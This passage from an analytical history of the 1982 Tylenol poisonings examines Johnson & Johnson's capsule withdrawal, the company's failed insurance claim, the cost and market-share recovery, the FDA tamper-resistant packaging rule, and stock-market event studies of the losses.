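The liability policies covered sums that the company had to pay "by reason of the liability" imposed on it by law for personal injuries. McNeil argued that this included the cost of preventing injuries. If it had left the capsules on sale and more people had died, their families would have sued, and the insurers would have had to pay. McNeil said its $100 million recall had saved the insurers from those claims, so they should reimburse it. Lawyers call such spending mitigation. The main precedent was *Leebov*, a 1960 Pennsylvania case in which a small building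 contractor caused a landslide that brought down the porch of a house. He shored up the hillside to prevent further damage, and the court made his insurer pay for the work.

Barry rejected the claim on several grounds. She held that liability insurance covers what other people claim from the insured, while recall insurance covers the insured's own costs, and that Johnson and Johnson had knowingly gone without recall insurance. The company had also not acted as though it believed it was covered. It did not consult the insurers during the recall, although she thought it had time to, and it never submitted a claim before suing. It also obtained a lower premium when it renegotiated the policy after the poisonings.

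Barry also found that liability had not caused the recall. Burke had testified in a deposition that the company had both moral and business reasons for it. Judge Lacey, who heard the arguments before he retired, asked what catastrophe the company had been stopping, and its lawyer said it was the deaths of an unknown number of people. Pressed on whether this was the main reason, the lawyer said, "I think it was the principal factor." Barry understood the company to have conceded that it wanted to prevent deaths, calm the public and restore Tylenol's market position. A payment made for those reasons is not made by reason of legal liability. The company also denied that it was liable for the first seven deaths, which made it awkward to say that it was limiting that liability.

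McNeil's remaining argument was that refusing to pay would discourage other companies from acting in time. Barry replied that companies already had enough reasons to act. McNeil had said that its primary reason was moral and would have been sufficient alone. It also stood to lose much of its market share if it did not act promptly. And a company that knowingly let the harm continue would almost certainly be found out, because so many people would have to know about the decision. She accepted McNeil's view that most American companies would behave as well as it had, although federal auditors a decade earlier had seen drug makers take weeks to start recalls.

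The company's account of its motives is not fully reliable. A motive of saving lives supported its insurance claim, which treated the withdrawal as mitigation, whereas no liability insurer would cover the ordinary business expense of rescuing a brand. The moral explanation also helped its public reputation. The company could hardly cite fear of lawsuits as a motive, because it was fighting the cases over the seven deaths and denied any responsibility for them. Its admission of business motives is more credible, because it could only weaken the claim.

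Barry's acceptance of the moral motive is weaker evidence than it looks. She decided the case without a trial, and the insurers had no reason to dispute that the company had acted out of conscience, because that motive helped their case. She also did not need to decide how much each motive had mattered. Near the start of her opinion she wrote that "whatever the motive", no further deaths had occurred and the company had scored a business coup.

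### Liability for continuing to sell

To show that the recall had saved the insurers money, McNeil had to argue that further deaths would have been its fault. It said in its complaint and briefs that it would have been negligent, or grossly negligent, if keeping Tylenol on the market had caused more deaths. This claim served McNeil's interests, but it doesn't rest only on the company's word, because a seller that knew someone was poisoning its product and kept selling it in packages anyone could open and reclose would have a poor defence when the next customer died.

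Barry used the admission against the company. Most states do not allow insurance against harm that a person causes intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence. If McNeil had knowingly left dangerous capsules on sale, its insurers might have owed nothing for the resulting deaths, in which case the recall saved them nothing. She drew a comparison with a sugar maker whose customers had complained of chlorine in its sugar, but which failed to warn another customer or recall the sugar from it. A court refused to make the sugar maker's insurer cover the resulting loss.

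She added that criminal liability "might well have attached" to further deaths. She contrasted this with a 1914 New Jersey case in which an innkeeper was charged with manslaughter after a customer got drunk and died in a freak accident. The court dismissed the charge because the innkeeper could not have foreseen the death, whereas Johnson and Johnson admitted that it had foreseen more poisonings.

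This remark was made in an insurance dispute four years later, and no prosecutor had threatened the company. Barry did not find that fear of prosecution or lawsuits had influenced anyone in October 1982, and the company's lawyer had disclaimed any such connection. But its executives would have seen the legal danger without a judge pointing it out. On the first morning Burke told Collins, himself a former general counsel of the company, to take a lawyer with him to the McNeil plant.

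The law therefore left the company freer than a mandate would have, but less free than "voluntary" suggests. It could legally have gone on selling capsules on 5 October and might have faced no penalty if nobody else had died. If somebody had, it could have faced large damages with no insurance to pay them. The company could still choose how to reduce the danger, however. Barry noted that McNeil had time to consider several ways of doing so and had apparently chosen "the most expensive means available". She did not list the cheaper ones, which might have included moving capsules behind the pharmacist's counter or withdrawing only the Extra-Strength kind.

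### An illustration of the commercial choice

A simple comparison shows when a company that cared only about money would have withdrawn the capsules. It should do so when

K + Dw < Ds + pL

K is the cost of taking the product back. Dw is the profit the company loses if it withdraws the product, and Ds is the profit it loses if it keeps selling while the authorities warn people against using it. The last term is the expected loss from another death, which is the probability of one, p, multiplied by its cost to the company, L.

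The company put K at $100 million before tax. The other numbers are assumptions, though some are based partly on figures in Moore's article. Before the poisonings, the company could expect to sell about $100 million of nonprescription Tylenol in the last quarter of 1982 and about $500 million of Tylenol in 1983. Suppose each dollar of lost sales costs 40 cents of profit. The company then has $240 million of profit at stake over those fifteen months.

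After the withdrawal, analysts predicted that sales would fall 70% in the last quarter of 1982, and some thought the company would be lucky to make half its expected sales in 1983. Losing half would mean $320 million in lost sales, so Dw is $128 million. Half was also the worst case that the McNeil executive Wayne Nelson described to Moore. Suppose that another death would cost the company $300 million in damages, lost later profits and harm to its other brands. The table shows how the choice depends on Ds.

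| Tylenol sales lost if capsules stay on sale | Ds | Net cost of withdrawing (K + Dw − Ds) | Withdrawal pays if the chance of another death exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24 million | $204 million | 68% |
| 50% | $120 million | $108 million | 36% |
| 70% | $168 million | $60 million | 20% |
| 90% | $216 million | $12 million | 4% |

In the first row, customers have hardly reacted, and withdrawing means giving up a healthy business. A purely commercial company would do it only if it thought another death more likely than not. In the last row, the business has nearly gone, so withdrawing costs little more than staying, and even a small risk of another death would be enough reason for such a company to withdraw. The recall bill is $100 million in every row, so withdrawal gets cheaper only because there are fewer sales left to lose.

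The shops further lowered the cost of withdrawal. Once they had cleared their shelves and McNeil had agreed to pay for collecting unsold bottles, the company had to pay part of K whatever Burke decided. If that part was half, the threshold in the second row falls from 36% to 19%. The threshold is just as sensitive to Dw. A company that expected a dramatic withdrawal to bring customers back sooner would put Dw well below $128 million, and halving it lowers the same threshold to 15%.

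It is hard to say which row describes 5 October, but the second and third are the most plausible. The collapse in tablet sales suggests a loss of at least two thirds at first, and in an early company survey 61% of Tylenol users said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future. Without more poisonings, though, some of them would probably have returned within fifteen months. On those two rows, the company would have needed to put the chance of another death above a threshold of between 20% and 36%, or a lower one if it had already committed itself to part of the recall. That estimate was not far-fetched, since the Chicago killer was still free and there was a copycat in California.

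Nobody at Johnson and Johnson is known to have done this calculation, and different assumptions would move every threshold. But it does show that a company with no moral concerns could have made the same decision on the same day. It also fits the timing. On Thursday 30 September, the company's situation was close to the first row, and it knew of only one bad lot. By Tuesday, sales had fallen further and the risk of more poisonings had grown.

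### Conscience and commerce

The moral explanation is that Johnson and Johnson put its customers' safety ahead of its profits, as the Credo required. The commercial explanation is that it gave up a season's sales of capsules to save the Tylenol name. Under either explanation, the company would act once it thought more people might die, so the withdrawal itself is not evidence for one over the other, and the details around it are more useful.

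The five-day delay fits the commercial explanation somewhat better. A company that put users before everything else would probably have stopped selling Extra-Strength capsules everywhere as soon as the FDA warned people not to take them. But until the Oroville poisoning, a careful person might have thought a local withdrawal was enough.

Commercial motives also explain why the parent company took over from McNeil. More than 47% of consumers soon learned from the news coverage that Johnson and Johnson owned Tylenol, and Burke told Moore that this bothered him. He wanted to protect the company's name, and he worried about provoking the poisoner into attacking its other products. Because baby products and Band-Aids were now at risk too, it made sense to spend more on the crisis than Tylenol alone would have justified.

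The moral explanation better fits Burke's behaviour on Monday 4 October. If his account is right, he was arguing for a national recall before anyone knew about Oroville. A manager looking for the cheapest defensible course would have followed the agencies' advice to wait and kept a record of it. A manager protecting the brand's long-term value might also have wanted an early recall, but that would have meant accepting a large, certain loss for an uncertain gain.

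The company's lack of concern about cost supports the same conclusion. Burke said that it was hard to convince McNeil's managers that "we didn't care what it cost to fix the problem". The lawsuit gives this some support, though he might have said it only because it would read well in a magazine. The company explained that nobody had thought about insurance until after the recall, and Barry believed this even though it did not help the company's case. People who were carefully weighing $100 million against the alternatives would probably have asked early on who would pay.

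There is less evidence that the Credo itself prompted the withdrawal. Neither Moore's long article, published eight weeks after the deaths, nor Barry's opinion mentions it, although both discuss the company's reasons for the withdrawal. The executives may have taken it for granted. But their moral concern can be explained without the Credo, since seven people had just died from taking their product and they had good reason to think that others might.

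The company would probably have taken Extra-Strength capsules off sale within a few more days out of commercial interest and fear of liability, whoever was in charge. Conscience seems to have made it act earlier and spend more freely than it had to. Burke did not distinguish sharply between the two motives. When he announced the new packaging in November, he called restoring Tylenol to its leading position in the market "a moral imperative as well as good business."

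## The cost of the withdrawal and the return of Tylenol, 1982 to 1984

Behof reported that Burke, announcing the new packaging at a news conference on 11 November 1982, said the $100 million cost of the withdrawal covered recalling, testing and destroying the capsules. The capsules' retail value, which Moore also put at over $100 million, is a separate figure: the amount shoppers would have paid for all 31 million bottles then in circulation.

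The company did not get all 31 million bottles back. Behof reported that it was paying to recall and destroy 22 million, about 71% of the total. Later accounts often give 31 million as the number returned. Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024), for instance, reports that 31 million bottles had left pharmacy shelves by November. Most of the other nine million had probably reached people's homes, where customers used the capsules or threw them away. Burke promised to replace discarded capsules free, without asking for proof of purchase.

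A cost of $100 million for 22 million bottles comes to about $4.50 each, at a time when the average bottle sold for a little over $3. The cost per bottle was higher than the retail price because the company had to pay for shipping and testing as well as refunds. The lower and higher estimates that Barry cited probably differ partly because they count different things. Her list of the company's responses includes developing the new packaging, surveying consumers and advertising, which are not ordinarily considered part of a recall.

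The cost of the recall was tax-deductible, so it reduced profit by only about $50 million. Johnson and Johnson charged all of this to the third quarter of 1982, when it earned 51 cents a share, down from 78 cents a year earlier. The nationwide withdrawal did not begin until 5 October, so those results include the cost of the recall but almost none of the lost business. Tylenol sales initially fell by 80%, which affected later quarters.

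Winning customers back added to the cost. Burke expected to spend $30 million to $40 million on coupons and free replacements. Later estimates for the whole episode are higher. EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol* gives $240 million, and TIME's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* gives $300 million, including promotion of the new packages. The group's overall profits do little to show which figure is right. Profits grew by an average of 16.9% a year between 1976 and 1982, and growth then slowed, but The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride* described the slowdown as a more basic problem than the poisonings.

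### Surveys and the decision to keep the name

Many people in advertising expected the brand to disappear. Jerry Della Femina, who ran a New York agency, told the New York Times that "you will not see the name Tylenol in any form within a year", according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Burke ruled out the obvious alternative, selling the same drug under another name, from the start. In November he said that doing so would have been misleading.

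In a letter to the health secretary, Johnson & Johnson argued that abandoning the Tylenol name would mean "yielding to a new form of economic terrorism". It also cited an obligation to employees and stockholders to restore the business, which would have been reason enough. Under a new name, the company would have been selling the same pill as its competitors without the reputation that had let it outsell them.

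In mid-October Burke asked the advertising agency Young & Rubicam to start polling consumers. Moore reported that 94% of those surveyed knew Tylenol had been involved in the poisonings. Among Tylenol users, 87% realised the maker was not responsible. Yet 61% of users said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future, and 50% said the same even of Tylenol tablets.

Many users still did not want Tylenol, even though most did not blame the company. More advertising about the company's innocence could not have changed this much, because most users already believed in it. They needed a way to tell that the next bottle was safe, and better packaging could give them one.

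The surveys also showed that frequent users were much more willing to return than occasional ones. The company decided to concentrate on its old customers and not seek new ones for a year or two. A later survey, which Burke described in November, supported this plan. It found that 75% of regular Tylenol customers would buy the product in a tamper-resistant container, while 80% of people who were not regular users had little interest in ever using it.

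The change from 61% unlikely to buy to 75% willing does not reliably show how much trust recovered, because the two surveys asked different questions. The second asked about a new container, and its 75% figure was for regular customers, who had been more loyal all along. Burke was also using the result to justify a relaunch. Joseph Chiesa, McNeil's president, told Moore that consumer research "reflects attitudes and not behavior", and that the only real test was to put the capsules back on the shelves.

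### The relaunch

The company's first step was to keep customers on tablets through the exchange offer it had made during the recall. Customers could have cash instead, according to an Associated Press story in the Oregon Daily Emerald. An Extra-Strength capsule from a jar of 100 cost about five and a half cents, and a tablet about a penny less, so a customer who switched permanently to tablets would bring in almost a fifth less money per dose. Michael LeConey, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, told Moore that much of the growth in painkiller revenue had come from the move to capsules, and the company therefore had a strong financial reason to bring capsules back.

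At the end of October, Burke assembled 2,259 salespeople from all the group's American subsidiaries and sent them to persuade doctors and pharmacists to recommend Tylenol tablets. They had made a million visits or calls by the end of the year, according to TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), which is more than 400 each. McNeil had built the brand the same way in the 1960s, before it advertised to the public. A doctor's recommendation was also useful because it did not depend on customers trusting Tylenol's maker.

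The company then introduced a new package. The flaps of the outer box were glued shut, a tight plastic seal covered the cap and neck of the bottle, and a foil seal covered its mouth. Customers had to tear all three to reach the capsules, and the package carried a printed warning not to use the product if the seals were broken. The packaging cost 2.4 cents a package, which the company said it would absorb. Tampering was still possible, but customers could now check a bottle for signs of it.

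Choosing when to return was difficult. If the capsules came back while people were still frightened, they might fail to sell, which would confirm that the brand was finished. But a long delay would give competitors time to win over Tylenol's customers. The company moved quickly, and the first repackaged capsules reached shops in December, about ten weeks after the recall.

From 21 November the company also offered coupons worth $2.50 towards any Tylenol product. TIME reported that it gave away 80 million of them. The average bottle of capsules cost a little over $3, so a nervous customer with a coupon could try Tylenol again for almost nothing. If customers had redeemed every coupon, the company would have paid out $200 million. Burke's estimate of $30 million to $40 million implies that he expected them to redeem at most one in five. TIME's later estimate of $300 million for the whole episode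 equals the $100 million recall plus the face value of all the coupons. If someone calculated it by adding those two figures, it is much too high.

Burke also defended the company on the television programmes Donahue and 60 Minutes. The advertisements were restrained, and in one a woman explained that she had first taken Tylenol in hospital after her son was born. In 1983 the company began to replace some capsules with caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped pills, according to Retro Report. Caplets are harder to poison because they cannot be opened. The company stopped selling capsules in 1986, after another poisoning.

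### How much of the market came back

Accounts of the recovery disagree. In some, Tylenol is back to normal within months, and in others it regains about 80% of its market share in a year. Barry wrote in her 1986 opinion that it had "in short order exceeded" its former share. Most of the disagreement disappears when the figures are arranged by date.

Tylenol's share of the painkiller market started at 35% according to Moore and TIME, or 37% according to Behof, and fell to a low of 7%. A fall from 35% to 7% is exactly 80%, so the 7% share and the 80% drop in sales may well be the same measurement expressed in two ways.

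A market-research firm's figures, published in the Oregon Daily Emerald, support a collapse on that scale. Regular aspirin products made up 63% of painkiller sales in the week before the news and 89% in the week after. All other painkillers, including Tylenol and its acetaminophen competitors, fell from 37% to 11%, so Tylenol alone must have had less than 11%. Its starting share was probably closer to 35% than 37%, since 37% would leave no room for the competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reported that retail orders for Tylenol capsules fell by only 25% in the first two weeks, which is hard to believe because the company withdrew all the capsules during that time.

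*The Tylenol Murders*, a case study by the public-relations firm Communiqué PR, puts Tylenol's market share at 24% in December 1982. It is a weak source, but press reports that Christmas also said Tylenol had regained most of its position. TIME put the share at nearly 29% in October 1983, and its 1986 article gave 34% for 1985. Citeline's trade-press report *McNeil Tylenol caplet and tablet production is running triple time* put it at slightly over a third by early 1986.

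| Date | Tylenol's share of the painkiller market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | 35% or 37% | Moore; Behof |
| First week after the deaths | Below 11% | Calculated from the Oregon Daily Emerald |
| Low point, autumn 1982 | 7% | TIME |
| December 1982 | 24% | Communiqué PR |
| October 1983 | Nearly 29% | TIME |
| 1985 | 34% | TIME |
| Early 1986 | Slightly over one third | Citeline |

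If the December figure is roughly right, Tylenol regained about 17 percentage points in the first three months and only five in the next ten. Most of the new capsules were still on their way to shops during the early gain, so it probably owed a lot to tablets, coupons and loyal customers who just needed reassurance. The remaining customers took much longer to return, and some never did.

The claim of an 80% recovery is accurate for October 1983, when Tylenol's 29% market share was 83% of its earlier 35%. Retail Brew's figures, a fall from 37% to 7% and a return to 30%, give 81%. People who say that Tylenol recovered within months usually mean that it was the leading brand again. That was true even at 24%, about a third below its earlier share, because all the Anacin products together had held only 12.3% before the poisonings.

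Barry's claim that Tylenol exceeded its old market share does not fit the figures. Three years after the deaths, Tylenol had roughly regained that share and may have been a percentage point short. Barry mentioned the recovery only as background to the insurance dispute, so nobody had reason to contest her claim. It would have been correct for sales. The market grew from about $1.2 billion in 1982 to $1.6 billion in 1985, so Tylenol's share was worth about $420 million a year before the poisonings and $540 million in 1985, an increase even after inflation.

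By October 1983 Tylenol was already doing better than the gloomier analysts had predicted. Its 29% share of a $1.2 billion market was worth about $350 million a year, while they had thought it would be lucky to reach $250 million.

Comparing Tylenol's share with its old one still understates the loss, because the brand had been growing. McNeil's executives had expected more than 50% of the market by 1986. Given the size of the market in 1985, the gap between 50% and 34% was worth about $250 million a year in sales. TIME noted that Anacin-3, Panadol and Datril were competing harder in 1983 than before, and the poisonings had given them the opportunity. At least some of the gap therefore belongs among the costs, though the executives' forecast may have been too optimistic.

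### The packaging rule

While the company was preparing its relaunch, the FDA was making safer packaging compulsory. Within days of the deaths, Hayes had asked the Proprietary Association, which represented makers of nonprescription drugs, to set up a task force. Its technical experts met twice in early October, and the association recommended a standard later that month. The FDA issued its rule on 5 November, five weeks after the first deaths. Agencies normally publish a proposal and consider comments before making a rule final, but the FDA skipped that step because each new report of tampering made further attempts more likely.

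The rule, which is in the Alaska State Legislature file, covered nearly all nonprescription drugs, apart from skin products, toothpastes and insulin. It also covered mouthwashes and a few other cosmetics. Each package had to have "an indicator or barrier to entry" that would give customers visible evidence of tampering if it was broken or missing. The seal had to have a distinctive design or be hard to replace. Manufacturers also had to state on a label what customers should look for. The FDA listed eleven kinds of packaging that could meet the standard, such as shrink bands, blister packs and foil seals, and let each manufacturer choose. It banned the word "tamper-proof" as misleading because no package could be completely secure against tampering.

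The deadlines came in stages:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7 February 1983 | Makers must use tamper-resistant packages for capsules, liquids and other vulnerable products |
| 5 May 1983 | The same for tablets and suppositories; all covered products must have warning labels and distinctive seals |
| 6 February 1984 | Shops may no longer sell older stock without tamper-resistant packaging |

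The FDA set an earlier deadline for tamper-resistant packaging on capsules than on tablets because capsules were easier to poison. It staggered the deadlines because much of the packaging machinery had to be built to order, and some of it took up to two years to arrive. A single early deadline could have left shops without ordinary medicines.

The rule also overrode any state or local packaging requirement that differed from it. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had passed an ordinance on 4 October requiring sealed containers, and other places were considering their own. Without the federal rule, a national manufacturer might have faced dozens of incompatible standards. Johnson and Johnson supported a uniform federal regulation in its letter to the health secretary two days before the rule appeared, calling it necessary to restore consumer confidence.

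Johnson & Johnson also had a competitive interest in a federal packaging rule. A company that adopts better packaging alone takes on a cost its rivals avoid, whereas the rule made every manufacturer pay. The FDA estimated the cost at one to two cents a package on about two billion packages a year, or $20 million to $40 million annually across the industry. Because the cost per package didn't depend on the product's price, it was a larger share of the price of cheap products. Two cents is 2% of the price of a $1 bottle of aspirin, but about 0.7% of the price of a $3 bottle of Tylenol.

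Johnson and Johnson also planned to have its new capsules in most shops by 1 January, five weeks before its competitors had to start packing theirs in sealed containers. If Tylenol had been the only painkiller with a warning about broken seals, the label might have reminded shoppers of the murders, but every brand came to carry one.

These advantages were small, however. The rule required one barrier and Tylenol's package had three, so competitors could comply for less than 2.4 cents. The FDA expected most manufacturers to adopt safer packaging even without a rule, either to reassure their customers or to satisfy local laws. The competitors' trade association had recommended the standard, so Johnson and Johnson can hardly have forced it on them. The rule made the whole industry bear the future cost of safer packaging, but it did not repay Johnson and Johnson for the withdrawal, which the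 company had paid for alone.

### The Federal Anti-Tampering Act

President Reagan signed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act in October 1983, according to EBSCO. The act made tampering with any consumer product a federal crime. State law already punished murder, but the act gave federal prosecutors a charge designed for cases like the Tylenol poisonings.

The first person sentenced under the Act was Stella Nickell, who received two 90-year terms in 1988, according to Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering* (2022). She had killed her husband with cyanide in capsules of Excedrin, another painkiller. She contaminated other bottles to make his death look like part of a random poisoning and collect more insurance money, and one of those bottles killed a stranger.

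Neither the Act nor the packaging rule changed the law on drug recalls, so the FDA still had no power to order one. That power may have seemed unnecessary because the company had voluntarily removed the product within a week.

### How the case became a model

The withdrawal was already becoming a lesson for managers before Tylenol had fully recovered. In October 1983, TIME predicted that business schools would probably study Burke's decision for a long time. It told the story much as Burke had told it to Moore, but added that some of Burke's colleagues had also opposed the recall. It also quoted a Wall Street sceptic, who thought the managers had been quick to present themselves as "self-sacrificing servants of the people" and had made customers feel they owed the company their help.

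The prediction was correct. By 1989 Harvard Business School had produced teaching cases on Burke's career that covered the poisonings. The Defense Department uses the episode to train its public affairs officers, according to Retail Brew. In Wake Forest University's *Marketing Professor Sheri Bridges Weighs in on Drug Recall Practices*, Bridges said that in her 20 years of teaching the episode had always been used as an example of how a company should respond. Della Femina, the advertising executive, had joked that he wanted anyone who could save Tylenol to turn his water cooler into a wine cooler. In 1983 Johnson and Johnson's agency sent him a water cooler full of wine.

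Much of this teaching concerns communication. Alan Hilburg, a public-relations executive who advised the company in 1982, said they had expected the public to judge them on their response and not on the cause of the problem. This is useful advice for a company already in trouble, but it is less helpful to a manager who must decide, on uncertain evidence, whether to stop selling a profitable product. The case is also famous partly because it ended well. If Tylenol had stayed at 7% of the market, Burke's decision would have been just as conscientious, but business schools might have taught it as a warning or not at all.

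The company first recalled one lot, then withdrew Tylenol nationwide five days later. Retellings have also simplified this part of the story. Pharmacy Times, which calls the response the gold standard for companies in a crisis, says the company recalled more than 31 million bottles "immediately" after investigators connected the deaths to Tylenol.

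## Whether the withdrawal paid: stock-market studies since 1985

The usual evidence that the withdrawal paid is Tylenol's return to about a third of the painkiller market. But market share does not measure the cost of the recall and the coupons, or any harm to Johnson and Johnson's other products. Share prices should reflect all of these, because investors value a company by what they expect it to earn over many years.

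Moore reported that Johnson and Johnson's shares stood at $46⅛ on the night before the poisonings, up from the low 20s two years earlier. They fell seven points, or 15%, within a few days and then settled in the low 40s. These raw prices reflect both the news about Tylenol and everything else that was moving share prices at the time.

### How an event study works

An event study is a way of separating the two. The researcher takes a period before the event and estimates how the company's shares normally move with the market. This gives a predicted return for each day around the event, and the difference between the actual return and the prediction is the abnormal return:

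abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the shares' average daily drift, and b is how far they usually move when the market moves by 1%. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a chosen run of days, the event window. *Steps for Conducting an Event Study*, part of an online statistics guide, calls the sum the cumulative abnormal return. Finally, the researcher tests whether this sum is larger than the shares' ordinary ups and downs would produce.

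Suppose a drug company's shares have no drift and usually rise 0.9% when the market rises 1%. On a day of bad news, the market rises 1% and the shares fall 5%. The predicted return was 0.9%, so the abnormal return is −5.9%. The next day the market rises 2% and the shares rise 1%. The predicted return was 1.8%, so the abnormal return is −0.8%, even though the shares went up. The two abnormal returns add up to a cumulative abnormal return of −6.7%, which for a company worth $8 billion is a loss of $536 million.

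The method assumes that investors learned the news within the window, judged its consequences sensibly and heard nothing else important about the company at the same time. Unrelated news tends to average out in a study of many companies, but it may not in a study of one.

### Recalls of drugs and cars

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied the method to drug and car recalls. They found that companies lost far more in market value than they spent on the recalls. Later economists summarise the estimate as a loss of about twelve times the direct costs. The usual interpretation is that a recall damages goodwill. Maloney (1999), in *Brand Names*, a set of economics lecture notes, adds that a company may lose the goodwill of distributors or franchise holders as well as customers.

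Investors often see a recall coming, which makes its effect harder to measure. If a recall will cost shareholders C and investors already think it has probability p, the company's value falls by pC before the announcement and by only the remaining (1 − p)C on the day. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, describe how Jarrell and Peltzman handled this. Where they could, Jarrell and Peltzman dated the event from the first report of a serious defect. They also set p at 10%, because the car makers in their sample had averaged two or three major recalls a year between 1967 and 1981, or about one in every ten two-week periods. The adjustment had little effect on their results.

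Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the evidence on cars and found much weaker signs of a loss. Bromiley and Marcus then collected a new sample of 147 major recalls by the four large American car makers, from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They kept the 91 that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in the previous year. For each, they examined returns from 15 trading days before the announcement to 10 days after. They predicted returns from the company's own average over 229 earlier days, a simpler method than the formula above.

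Share prices recovered most of their losses about a week after the recalls. The remaining losses came mostly from Chrysler, which was financially vulnerable, and from 1977 and 1978, when the government was enforcing safety law vigorously. Individual recalls showed no consistent pattern. Investors may therefore sell a company's shares after a recall mainly when they think the company is fragile or expect more trouble.

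Bromiley and Marcus also showed that investors could cut a company's value by more than the direct cost of a recall even if its reputation was unharmed. If investors predict how often a company will have recalls from its recent record, each new recall makes them expect more, and the fall in the share price includes the expected cost of those future recalls. The same could be true of Tylenol, because after October 1982 anyone valuing Johnson and Johnson had to allow for another poisoning.

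### What Johnson and Johnson's shareholders lost

Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, studied the Tylenol poisonings and found that Johnson and Johnson's stock-market losses far exceeded its direct costs and the losses it shared with other painkiller makers. Mitchell took this as evidence of lost brand capital and as support for a 1981 theory by the economists Klein and Leffler. In their theory, customers who cannot easily check a product's quality pay extra for a trusted name. A company could make a quick profit by selling them something worse, but it keeps quality up for fear of losing that extra money on all its later sales.

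Johnson & Johnson, however, had not sold anyone a worse product. Maloney, who worked with Mitchell on a study of air crashes, points out that nobody knows whether customers regarded the tampering as a failure of quality. In the crash study, airlines lost significant market value after accidents that were arguably their fault and little or nothing after the others. By that standard, Johnson & Johnson's shareholders should have lost little, since most Tylenol users did not blame the company. But a passenger can regard a crash as bad luck that is unlikely to recur, while Tylenol buyers in 1982 knew that the poisoner had not been caught and that the bottle was easy to open.

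Mitchell also looked at later poisonings of painkillers. Only the second Tylenol case, in 1986, came with significant stock-market losses, which Mitchell attributed to the other brands having much less brand capital to lose. That is plausible, but losses in those cases would have been difficult to detect with this method anyway. If a brand earns 1% of its owner's profits, its complete destruction should lower the share price by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily price change.

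A Virginia Tech thesis, *Use of Event Studies to Estimate Brand Value* (2002), reworked Mitchell's estimate. It compared the stock-market loss with other measures of the brand's value, such as the cost of developing it and the change in its income. It summarizes Mitchell's result cautiously, attributing the loss "at least in part" to damage to the brand.

Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, estimated that Johnson and Johnson's market value fell by about 29%, or $2.31 billion. Those figures imply the company had been worth about $8 billion. At that value, the seven-point fall that Moore reported equals only about $1.2 billion.

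The quoted price fell by much less than 29% during those weeks. A 29% fall would have taken the shares from $46⅛ to about $33, but Moore, writing in November, had them in the low 40s. Most of the difference is probably due to the rest of the American market, which was rising fast that autumn. The Standard & Poor's 500 index gained about 11% in October alone. Shares that normally moved in line with the index should have risen from $46⅛ to about $51. If they were at $42 instead, they had fallen 9% in price but had an abnormal return of about −20%. A different event window could account for the rest.

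| Measure | Share of company value | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recall bill after tax | 0.6% | $0.05 billion |
| Recall bill before tax | 1.3% | $0.1 billion |
| Fall in price to $42 | 9% | $0.7 billion |
| Seven-point fall reported by Moore | 15% | $1.2 billion |
| Price of $42, allowing for an 11% market rise | 20% | $1.6 billion |
| Dowdell and colleagues | 29% | $2.31 billion |

Whichever estimate is right, the recall's cost was a small part of the loss. The lower estimate, the seven-point fall, was twelve times the recall's pre-tax cost, and the estimate by Dowdell and colleagues was 23 times that cost.

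That estimate looks too high to represent the Tylenol brand alone. Tylenol had earned between 15% and 20% of the group's profits. If investors valued those profits at the same rate as the rest, Tylenol was worth between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion, well below the estimated loss of $2.31 billion. They might have valued Tylenol more highly because it was growing, or feared for the company's baby products and Band-Aids. Some of the estimated loss may also come from an error in the prediction. When the market rises 11%, the predicted rise is 11% if b is 1 and 7.7% if b is 0.7, a difference of over $250 million for an $8 billion company.

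Maloney says the advertising that restored Tylenol over the following year cost about as much as shareholders had lost. This is hard to accept, because the highest published estimate of the whole episode's cost, including promotion, is $300 million, well below any of the stock-market losses in the table.

### The losses of other drug companies

Dowdell and colleagues studied 28 other pharmaceutical companies and found that their shares neither rose when the leading painkiller disappeared from shops nor fell around the poisonings. The companies lost value later, around the proceedings that led to the federal packaging rule, by an average of $310 million each, or $8.68 billion in all. The researchers concluded that the regulation was costly for the whole industry.

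The drug companies' loss was surprisingly large, more than 20 times what the packaging should have cost them. At an interest rate of 10%, the FDA's estimate of $20 million to $40 million a year forever is equivalent to a single payment of $200 million to $400 million. Investors may have expected stricter rules to follow, or a lasting decline in sales of nonprescription medicines. The study also measured all 28 companies, which were in the same industry, during the same month. Anything else that made drug shares lag behind a rising market would have affected them all, so the results are much weaker evidence than results from 28 companies in different years would be.

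### The cost that nobody could observe

None of these estimates shows whether the withdrawal paid, because popular accounts of the case run together three different amounts.

- P is the damage that the poisonings would have done whatever the company decided, because people had died and customers were frightened.
- W is the extra cost of withdrawing the capsules, including the recall bill and the profit on capsules that the company could otherwise have sold.
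- N is the extra loss the company would have suffered by leaving the capsules on sale, for instance through sales bans or further deaths.

The withdrawal paid if Johnson & Johnson would have lost more by leaving the capsules on sale than it lost by withdrawing them. The size of the loss from the poisonings themselves doesn't affect this comparison, because the company would have borne that loss either way.

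Mitchell estimated P + W, as did Dowdell and colleagues, but they had no way to estimate N. Suppose P + W was $2.3 billion, including $200 million for W. If N was $1 billion, the withdrawal saved shareholders $800 million. If N was $50 million, it cost them $150 million. Johnson and Johnson's shares would have followed the same path in both cases, because N depends on events that never took place. The $2.31 billion estimate is therefore not evidence that the withdrawal was a mistake, nor is the comeback that TIME celebrated in 1983 evidence that it was profitable. The comeback suggests that P + W turned out smaller than investors had feared, but Tylenol might also have recovered after a cheaper response.

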